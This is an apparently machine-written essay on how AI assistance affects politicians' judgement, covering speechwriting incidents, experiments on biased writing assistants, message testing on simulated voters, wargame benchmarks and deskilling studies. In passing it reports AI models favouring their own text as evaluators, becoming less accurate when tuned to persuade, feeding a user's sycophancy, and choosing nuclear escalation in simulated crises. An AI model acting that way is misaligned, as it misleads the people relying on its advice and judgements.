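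On 13 November a train passenger photographed an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, using ChatGPT on a speech Burnham was about to give to the Welsh Labour conference in Cardiff. The aide asked how to make it "a little more emotive", according to Lloyd's *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (2026). New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the aide wanted feedback on a draft "that had already been written". The government also said that Burnham's speech contained none of ChatGPT's suggestions. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) points out that the government didn't say who had written the draft. Nothing suggests that Burnham knew about the request.

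Representative Anna Paulina Luna has given two different explanations of her office's "Claude responded" slip in June. The New Republic reported that she first wrote that her staff had used AI to check the amendment summary's spelling and grammar. She later defended the aide to The Washington Post by saying, "There's nothing illegal about him doing a summary." The difference matters because whoever summarises an amendment decides which parts of it other members will notice. Luna also said that AI never drafts legislation, because the House office that writes bill text is not allowed to use it, according to The Advocate (2026).

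The third politician, Bill Oliver, sits in the legislature of New Brunswick, Canada. During a speech about watchdog offices, he read out a chatbot's introduction to its answer: "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section". Spider's Web's *Polityk miał wygłosić ważne przemówienie. Odczytał instrukcję od chatbota* (2026) recounts that the clip spread online some weeks later. The rest of the line contrasted the new version with a series of short points, so somebody had apparently given the chatbot an outline or an earlier draft. Oliver may have chosen every argument himself and left only the phrasing to AI, but he can't have read the text attentively before the speech.

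Politicians have long read out speeches written by others. Allen notes that many Welsh members used to read whatever a busy researcher had written for them, and he sees no obvious fall in the standard of speeches. If AI now simply does the researcher's writing, a politician who never thought about her speeches has lost nothing. The change matters more for politicians and researchers who used to think while they wrote.

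### What a slanted writing assistant does to the writer

Ben Carr, a Liberal member of the Canadian parliament, doesn't use AI, because he wants to speak in his own voice. He told The Canadian Press that having AI write a whole speech would be "somewhat problematic", but that members could still represent their communities while using it "to generate your thoughts and your views and your perspectives". He may only have meant that AI can help people organise their thoughts. Taken literally, though, his distinction is backwards, because a politician gives up more independent judgement by taking her views from AI than by taking her sentences from it.

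*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) provided the first substantial evidence that AI help with writing can change the writer's views. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their text, and the researchers had secretly set it up to favour one side. These participants' posts shifted towards their assistant's side, and so did the opinions they stated in a survey afterwards.

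The suggestions may have given people arguments they hadn't considered, as a newspaper article would, but that can't fully explain this result. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people on more political topics, including standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Some participants received suggestions while they wrote, and others saw similar suggestions as a fixed text. The writing assistant changed attitudes more than the fixed text did, so something about composing a text with the suggestions seems to have made people adopt them.

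Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased or that it had influenced them. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect, so a notice on an office's login page may not solve the problem. Similarly, in research on automation bias, instructions to check a system's output didn't reliably prevent errors.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) came closer to a politician's work in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and let them talk freely with a chatbot that was liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, people gave opinions on obscure policies. In another, they played a mayor who had to divide money between public safety, education, welfare and veterans' services. After talking with a liberal or conservative chatbot, people moved towards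 its side in both tasks, even when its politics were the opposite of their own. Those who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but the relationship was weak.

None of these participants was a politician, and nearly all the effects were on opinions that people gave minutes later. Real mayors have made promises about their budgets and will face objections from the police union if they cut police funding. The experiments also used deliberately slanted assistants, while ordinary commercial models usually have a milder slant. The results therefore show that this kind of influence is possible and hard to notice, but not how much influence an average speech draft has. The results on obscure topics are the best guide to where it would matter. A senator probably won't change her mind about abortion because of an autocomplete suggestion, but she could easily form her first opinion about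 deep-sea mining while preparing a short speech on it.

### The aide may change more than the politician

If people change their opinions by composing an argument, the person who writes a speech with AI should be more affected than the person who reads it out. In an experiment that supports this, King and Janis (1956) gave students a script that argued for a position most of them disliked. Some only read it aloud, while others read it and then made the case again in their own words. Those who improvised changed their opinions more. A politician who reads an AI-written speech word for word may therefore believe it no more than she did before, and Oliver's speech presumably did not change his opinions.

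The same finding suggests that a leader who writes her own speech in favour of a tax cut is persuading herself of it, whether or not her arguments are good. If AI writes the speech, she may stay less convinced of her own side, which could help her to reconsider. But she also loses a chance to discover that an argument doesn't work. Writing can make people notice gaps, because they have to connect one claim to the next. Gaps are harder to see in a fluent draft, and a busy leader is unlikely to search for them.

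The aide who wrote the draft with an AI assistant will go on to write the briefing note, choose the statistics and suggest what the leader should say next. Any shift in the aide's views could therefore reach the leader later, as advice from somebody she trusts. None of the experiments tracked whether views pass from aide to leader in this way, so this remains a guess, but it suggests that researchers looking for AI's influence on leaders should study their staff first.

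A politician can also adopt an opinion because she believes it was already hers. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) gave people a political survey, secretly altered some of their answers and asked them to explain the altered ones. Many didn't notice and defended positions they hadn't taken. Their later answers shifted toward the altered ones, and some of the shift remained a week later. The parallel is loose, because a politician knows that somebody else drafted her speech. But after a year of speeches, interviews and posts, she may no longer remember which opinions she held when she took office and which she first read in a draft.

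One Democratic aide told The Washington Post that his office was exploring feeding his boss's past statements to AI so that it could write in her voice. This would partly protect her from a vendor's slant, since the drafts would start from what she has said before. It could also make her views harder to revise. A tool that imitates her speeches from 2022 will produce what she thought in 2022, and the drafts will sound so much like her that she has little reason to reconsider.

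Vendors' settings can also limit what a draft says. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, which is designed to refuse requests to criticise parties and politicians. This is an understandable precaution for taxpayer-funded software, but an aide who relies on it for everything will find it easier to write speeches praising a policy than speeches attacking the people behind it. A politician's speeches can therefore become milder without any change in the politician's views.

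### Words commit a politician even if she doesn't believe them

A speech can change what a politician does without changing what she thinks. For example, a prime minister's draft might say that the government "will look at the case for compensation" for workers at a closed steel plant. An aide asks a chatbot to make the passage more moving, and it writes "we will never abandon these families". If the prime minister says this, the families' lawyers will quote it, the finance ministry will have to say whether it means money, and she will look dishonest if it doesn't. She may end up paying compensation because an aide wanted the passage to sound better.

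Human speechwriters cause the same problem, but a good one knows that the finance minister hasn't agreed to any funding, and asks before strengthening a promise. Somebody would have to tell a chatbot that. The safest habit is to compare the old and new versions line by line for changes in what they promise, but an aide with an hour left before the speech may not do so.

The commitment also explains why drafting can affect leaders who discount advice. The experiments on power suggest that a confident leader will barely change her mind when an adviser recommends something. But she may read out a drafted sentence she has hardly considered, since it seems a matter of style, and then defend it because it is now her position. Luc Berthold, a Conservative member of the Canadian parliament who uses AI for research, described the first step, saying that when AI gives him a really good sentence he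 will "probably" use it. He added that its phrasing usually doesn't sound like him.

### Testing messages on people

Politicians who care about their image ask AI to write messages and also want to know which message works. To test this properly, a campaign shows each version to a different randomly chosen group, shows none to a control group, and then asks everyone the same question, such as whether they support the candidate. The effect of a message is the difference in support between the group that saw it and the control group.

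A campaign can learn things from such tests that it couldn't get from a consultant's rules of thumb. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed tests that American campaigns had run on more than 600 of their advertisements. Some advertisements persuaded people noticeably better than others, and the features that worked in one election didn't reliably work in the next.

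AI makes it almost free to write many versions of a political message. Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who write about technology and democracy, as saying that AI can produce written political messages "about as well as humans". Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, where the human messages came from ordinary people, not professionals. A candidate for a county board can now get a hundred versions of her leaflet in a morning, which only a presidential campaign could once have afforded.

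But more versions create a statistical trap. Suppose a campaign tests 20 messages on 500 people each, about half of whom support the candidate, and that all 20 are in truth equally persuasive. Chance alone moves each result by a typical amount of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points

If 20 messages are equally effective, the luckiest result will on average be about 1.9 standard errors, or 4.2 points, above the true figure. The campaign will seem to have found a better message even though none is better. With 100 messages, the average error in the top result grows to 5.6 points. Retesting the winner on new people would expose the mistake, but a candidate without a statistician may not know to do this, and may change her platform to match the "winning" message.

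### Testing messages on simulated voters

To save money, some campaigns and researchers replace real respondents with simulated ones. They tell a language model to answer as, say, a 58-year-old nurse from Ohio who votes in most elections, and repeat this for thousands of invented people. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), an early study that supported the idea, Argyle, Busby and colleagues described real survey respondents to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models, and found that its answers resembled those of the corresponding groups in several respects.

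Later tests were less encouraging. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT imitate Americans rating their feelings towards political and social groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the simulated people's answers varied less than real people's. Small changes in the prompt's wording altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2025) had an OpenAI model predict how individual Germans had voted in 2017. It predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left, and was more accurate for typical party supporters than for voters who were harder to classify.

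The missing variation is a serious fault for a campaign, because campaigns most need to understand atypical voters. A model that reproduces the usual opinions of nurses in Ohio will miss the nurse who is about to change her vote. These studies used old models, and current ones may well imitate people better. But even a perfect imitation of last year's voters would not include their reaction to a scandal that broke this morning. To find out whether the simulation still works, a campaign has to ask some real people.

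Large simulated samples also look more precise than they are. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the same formula gives 1 point for 10,000 simulated people. But the formula only accounts for chance in who is sampled. If the model overstates support for a policy by 6 points, simulating more people will not correct that error.

Message testing can also mislead a politician if the same model writes the messages and plays the voters. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models tend to rate their own text above text from other sources, even when people consider the two equally good. A candidate who tests an AI-written slogan against her own on simulated voters could therefore conclude that hers is worse, when the result reflects the model's preference for its own text. If her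 slogans lose several such tests, she may stop trusting her own judgement of what people in her district care about, even if the model never gives her a sycophantic or biased answer.

### What makes AI persuasive, and what it costs

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots. In it, 76,977 people in Britain each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far the conversation moved each person's opinion. Using personal data to tailor the messages to each person made little difference, although many people expect this to be what makes AI persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and a better instruction raised it by as much as 27%.

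The most effective instruction simply told the model to give people a lot of facts and evidence. Conversations that contained more factual claims persuaded people more. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, about 78% of claims were accurate under the other instructions, but only 62% were accurate when it was told to provide information. At those rates, a speech with ten factual claims would contain about four errors instead of about two.

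The researchers paid people to take part, and few voters would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot, so the effects on real voters would probably be much smaller. The loss of accuracy still matters to the politician, because the errors are in the text whether or not anyone pays attention to it. If she asks for the most convincing case for her policy, she is likely to get a dense list of facts, some of them false, and she will be the first person it persuades. Sycophancy makes this worse, since she already agrees with the conclusion and has no motive to check.

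A campaign that selects messages by testing them also trades accuracy for persuasion, even if it doesn't intend to. If a false claim moves people more than an accurate one, it will score higher, and the results that reach the candidate will show how persuasive each message was but not whether it was true. To prevent this, someone would have to check the facts in every version before testing. That takes much longer than generating the versions, so AI saves less time than it first appears.

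### How a message can choose the policy

Message testing does not harm a leader's judgement if she has already settled on a policy and only wants to explain it well, but in practice she can easily end up choosing a policy because its message tested well. Suppose a candidate for mayor is considering a rent freeze, a large building programme and faster planning appeals. She has her chatbot write a message for each and tests them. The rent freeze message does best by a wide margin, so she puts the policy in her launch speech. Journalists ask how long the freeze will last, her team invents an answer, and six months later the freeze is the main item in her programme. She chose it as the best opening for a speech, without ever concluding that it would do the most for tenants.

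The cost of choosing this way depends on how closely popularity follows merit. Take ten policies and give each a score for merit, by the candidate's own standards, on a scale where the average is 0 and about two-thirds of policies fall between −1 and 1. The best of ten will score about 1.54. If she picks the one that tests best instead, its expected merit is 1.54 multiplied by the correlation between test results and merit. With a correlation of 0.3, that is

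0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46

She does better than she would by picking at random, but gives up about 70% of what a good choice could have gained. If voters judge the policies as well as she does, the correlation is higher and the loss mostly disappears. The calculation also assumes that she can identify the best policy herself, which overstates most candidates' ability. The test is most harmful where a policy's costs are delayed or hard to explain, because respondents who see two sentences about a rent freeze have no reason to think about the flats that developers won't build.

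Politicians were consulting polls for generations before AI. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the political scientists Jacobs and Shapiro argued that American leaders mostly used polls to find attractive language for policies they had already chosen on other grounds. If leaders use AI in the same way, it will affect how they talk but not what they decide. Jacobs and Shapiro did not think this use of polls was good for democracy, since it helps leaders ignore what the public wants, but leaders who use polls this way are still relying on their own judgement.

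AI could weaken that separation by letting politicians test ideas earlier. A traditional poll took weeks and a good deal of money, so a campaign had to decide what was worth asking and could discuss a proposal before testing it. A candidate with simulated voters can test an idea as soon as she has it, before she has worked out whether she believes in it. If it tests badly, she may never think about it again or discuss it with anyone.

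A pollster normally tests options that the campaign proposes. A chatbot can write the options, predict how voters will react and recommend one, leaving the candidate only to approve it. Alexander George's objection to a custodian of the advisory process who also gives advice applies here, because nobody has the job of asking whether a better policy is missing from the list. A simple remedy is for the candidate to write down, before any test, which policy she prefers and why. She can then see whether the results changed her mind about the policy or only how she presents it.

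Elected politicians are supposed to care what people want, so a mayor who drops a plan because her voters hate it may be doing her job well. She keeps her independent judgement if she can explain why their opinion should prevail on this question and what evidence would make her resist it. This defence doesn't apply if she drops the plan because simulated voters dislike it, since she has then deferred to a language model's guess about her constituents.

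### How voters react

Voters are wary of politicians using AI, and more so the closer it comes to making decisions. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed people in Britain and Japan for *Democracy by algorithm?*. Nearly half of the British respondents did not support members of parliament using AI assistants, as Suvanto and colleagues report. People were even more opposed to AI making decisions in politicians' place. Many voters thus seem to distinguish between AI that assists politicians and AI that replaces them, as Burnham's office did when it answered questions about his aide by stressing who had written the speech.

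Suvanto and colleagues connect this with a pre-ChatGPT finding that British citizens care more about authenticity in politicians than about competence or even integrity. Ghostwritten speeches aren't very authentic either, but voters have had a century to get used to them and may get used to AI as well. Allen writes that his view of politicians who use AI has softened over the past six to twelve months.

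What people say in surveys may also have little effect on how they vote. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) asked Americans about different uses of AI in election campaigns. People strongly disapproved of deceptive uses, such as faked recordings, and objected less to AI that helps a campaign to write or organise. Yet learning that a party had used AI deceptively did little to reduce their liking for that party. Kristersson and Tuberville have both admitted to using AI, and Kristersson has another term as prime minister while Tuberville won his election for governor. Using AI could still have lost either of them votes that other advantages made up for.

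Politicians nonetheless have a motive to keep quiet about using AI. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on how people judge professors, managers, analysts and others who use AI at work. Those who disclosed it were trusted less than those who said nothing, and those exposed by someone else were trusted least. None of the experiments concerned politicians, but the incentives look similar. A politician who expects nobody to find out does best by saying nothing, which would explain why Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure in nearly 18,000 texts.

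A leader who hides her use of AI also makes it harder to protect her own judgement. She can't easily ask colleagues whether a draft has changed her position, and her staff have a reason to hide their own use from her. One British politician, whose speeches Pangram had flagged, denied to The Economist that he used AI and said he and his assistant had a running joke about how much his style resembled it. If his denial was sincere, he may have been reading out a chatbot's words without knowing it.

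## Whether AI advice improves decisions, and whether skill fades with use

AI advice can also improve a leader's views. A president who drops a bad plan after learning its cost from a chatbot has lost nothing. The risk from AI's influence therefore depends partly on whether people make better decisions with it. It also depends on what happens to their own ability over the years, because a leader who can't do the work without AI will struggle to check the AI's work.

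### Executives and the price of one share

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, published in the Harvard Business Review, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. According to Çelebi's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025), the participants first looked at a chart of the recent price and privately wrote down a forecast for one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the forecast in small groups and the others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then forecast again.

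Those who asked ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. This is a rough measure, because an executive may have copied an exact figure from the chatbot.

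The researchers think that ChatGPT projected Nvidia's past rise into the future and that its detailed, confident answers impressed people. In the discussions, people moderated their extreme forecasts to avoid looking naive. Discussion may also have helped because independent errors partly cancel out, which doesn't happen when everyone asks the same model.

The study's main weakness is that all the forecasts were for one share. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the same optimism would have looked like insight. Hundreds of forecasts of one price are strong evidence of how ChatGPT changes forecasts, but they are little evidence of whether the changes usually help. The version of ChatGPT used in the study also had no current market data, which chatbots can now look up. No group both asked ChatGPT and talked to peers, as an executive with a chatbot and a board would.

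Executives are poor forecasters without AI too. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) compares GPT-4's forecasts with a survey in which finance chiefs gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return. The ranges contained it only 36% of the time. GPT-4's ranges for individual shares were much better and less overconfident, but its average forecast was too optimistic, at a return of 2.2% a month, which would compound to about 30% a year. An executive might therefore do better to ask a chatbot for a range than for a single price.

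### Advice that helped the owners who were already doing well

Small business owners resemble first-time candidates more than executives do, because they often have no staff to consult. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied small business owners in Kenya who received business advice from GPT-4. According to Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), the advice improved results for owners with high revenue and worsened them for owners with low revenue.

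Shen and Tamkin call this an exception. In call centres, consulting, legal question-answering and writing, AI usually helps the least experienced workers most. This may be because a call-centre worker often needs a standard answer, which AI can supply, whereas a shopkeeper has to choose among suggestions that may not suit her shop. How much AI helps her therefore depends on the judgement she already has. Suppose a chatbot makes ten suggestions, of which four would each raise her profit and six would each lower it by the same amount. Her profit falls if she adopts all ten, but rises if she adopts the four good ones and only two of the bad ones.

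Other explanations are possible. Struggling owners may have asked about harder problems, or had less money to survive a mistake. Revenue is also an imperfect sign of judgement, since a shop can do well because of its location. But *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research on AI and founders, also concludes that the effect depends on founders' expertise, how they use AI, and their traits and values.

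If politics works in the same way, AI advice may not narrow the gap between strong and weak candidates as its supporters hope. A chatbot can write a competent leaflet for any candidate. But when it suggests ten ways to win over a hostile union, a candidate with good political judgement will gain more than one with poor judgement, and the weaker candidate may do worse than if she had not asked.

### When a person and AI do worse than one of them alone

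AI can improve a person's decisions even when the AI would have done better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone but, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

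The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). It combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 70% of those working alone. But in the only 171 comparisons that also tested AI by itself, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The margins of error of the old and new estimates overlap, so it isn't clear that this shortfall has grown.

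A person working with an AI does worse than the better of the two would alone when the person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. A leader who overrides a more accurate system usually does worse for the same reason. A person who is more accurate than the AI can more easily recognise its bad suggestions and still benefit from the good ones.

Dividing the work is one way to avoid this. Suppose a minister faces 100 yes-or-no questions. On the 50 about economics, the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 65% of the time. On the 50 about her coalition partners, the figures are reversed. Each of them alone would get 77.5% right. If both answered every question and she settled disagreements by coin toss, they would still get 77.5% right. If the AI answered the economic questions and she answered the rest, they would get 90% right.

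Vaccaro and colleagues did find better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations. Both findings are associations, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because they included only peer-reviewed work, many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than those leaders have now. Better models should help people more, but also make it harder for people to improve on what the AI could do alone.

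Some decisions only a leader has the right to make, so AI can't make them alone. For these, the evidence favours a leader using AI over deciding without it. But such decisions often rest on forecasts that need no democratic mandate. A prime minister deciding which region should bear a spending cut could accept a well-tested AI forecast of tax revenue without changing it, and use her own judgement to choose between regions.

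### AI in simulated foreign policy

Most of those experiments had answers that could be scored. Foreign policy questions often have no objectively correct answer, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. These researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, measured which options the models tend to recommend and did not grade the answers.

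Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalating disputes, intervening abroad, cooperating and forming alliances. In one, a country rejects a border treaty because the land contains valuable resources, and an AI model must recommend either accepting the border or sending troops to occupy the area. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

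Qwen2, Gemini and the smaller Llama recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude did. All seven models showed some bias by country, often recommending less force and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. American and Chinese presidents who described the same dispute might therefore get different advice. The scenarios gave the models little reason to treat the countries differently, though some of the difference could be reasonable because the countries have different allies and armies.

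In one scenario, reforms in a weaker state threaten the interests of another country's companies, and the models had to choose whether that country should stay out, act secretly against the weaker state's government or act against it openly. One of the country pairs is the United States and Venezuela. There was no human comparison, so nobody knows whether diplomats would have recommended force more or less often than the models did.

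In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes a random accident made an action more aggressive than the model had chosen.

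In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and the other two happened when accidents escalated choices by GPT-5.2 that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, usually holding back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. The study also covered only 21 games, so chance could have had a large effect on the results.

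The game's rules explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One of the two leaders was also described as unpredictable and willing to take high risks. A model that escalated may have been playing the game well, and its choices don't show what it would recommend to a president who wanted to avoid a war.

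A simulated leader differs from an adviser in other ways too. Payne's models had to choose an action on every turn, and nobody could overrule them. An adviser can call the question too vague or offer several options, and the leader can reject them all. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A closer test of advice would be to show experienced officials a model's recommendations and measure how their choices changed.

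Deadlines may still affect the advice a leader gets. If she tells a chatbot that she will lose everything unless she acts by midnight, it may recommend force even though it recommended patience the day before. She can check for this by asking again without mentioning the deadline.

Newer versions have since replaced all these models. Jensen and colleagues planned to repeat their test on later releases, and Payne said that some follow-up work had begun. Payne's own games partly update the earlier benchmark, because they used newer models from three of the same companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the less escalatory models in the benchmark, but Claude Sonnet 4 threatened all-out nuclear strikes in 64% of its games. Either the newer version or the different test could explain the change. Either way, a government can't assume that a model that looked cautious in one test will give cautious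 advice in a real crisis.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and leaving it unused

Three people might each accept a chatbot's summary of a budget without noticing a mistake. The first is a minister who could once analyse a budget but has lost the ability after ten years of reading summaries. The second is a young aide who has read only summaries and never learned how. The third is a minister who still has the skill but doesn't bother to use it. Each case needs different evidence and a different remedy, though people often describe all three as AI making someone less capable.

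To show that the first minister lost a skill, researchers would need to have tested him before he began using AI. They would need to compare the aide with beginners who learned without AI. The third minister would perform as well as ever if AI were taken away and he had a good reason to try. The first minister needs practice, the aide needs teaching, and the third minister needs more time or a stronger incentive.

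*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why evidence about AI's effect on skills is hard to get. Companies have records of how millions of people use AI, but these mostly show people applying abilities they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people form new abilities, but not on that scale. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning across society, because neither kind of evidence could establish it. Surveys of how often politicians use AI could not establish that their skills are eroding either.

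### Students and programmers who learned less

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI help stops people from acquiring a skill. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

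KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, and did about as well as them on the test. Success in practice did not show how much either group of ChatGPT users had learned.

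A leader has to judge whether the AI's answer is right, so a test without AI is probably still relevant even if adults will nearly always have AI at work. It is less relevant for a skill like long division, which they may no longer need. Teenagers practising for a school test may have less reason to learn than adults whose careers depend on the subject.

Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with adults learning something relevant to their work. They recruited 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, an add-on for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

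Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. On average, the AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on questions to the assistant.

Errors may explain the gap, because people learn by working out how to fix them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI.

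How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to check and fix the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
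| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have learned more anyway. The experiment also lasted about an hour, and the researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study. The work came from a research programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so the result hardly served its commercial interests.

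Shen and Tamkin also describe a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants without technical training who did data science with AI. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' new abilities disappeared when they lost access to it. The consultants had never had these skills on their own, so this was not a case of skill fading. Similarly, a candidate who sounds like an expert on pensions after a morning with a chatbot may be unable to answer an interviewer's question that she didn't prepare for.

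### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

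If AI caused the fall, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctor would previously have found. But the study wasn't randomised, and according to the review, the patients, the season or other trends may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also using AI with other patients during the second period, so they may have kept the skill but got used to looking less carefully.

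*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

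| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods for either group. They suggest that the fall in Poland might disappear some time after doctors stop using AI.

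The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors' last period came on average about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss caused by AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in their last period. Since AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, they may never have relied on it much.

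By contrast, a third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. With so few doctors, a couple of talented trainees could produce that result. Together, the three studies suggest that doctors may be less careful without AI during periods when they use it regularly, but the studies don't show a lasting loss of skill.

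### How much of this applies to political judgement

Political judgement includes many skills, such as reading a budget, questioning an official, guessing how an ally will react and deciding how much risk a country should take. A legislator who predicts the vote on a bill learns within weeks whether she was right, but a minister who reforms pensions may wait 20 years to learn the result, and even then nobody can say how much of it she caused.

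Programmers learn from error messages that appear within seconds. A minister gets slow feedback and few clear corrections, so she may learn less from doing the work herself and lose less by letting AI do it. But if her skill did fade, she would have no measure like a quiz score or a detection rate to show it. She might go on feeling as capable as before, especially since AI can increase people's confidence even when it misleads them.

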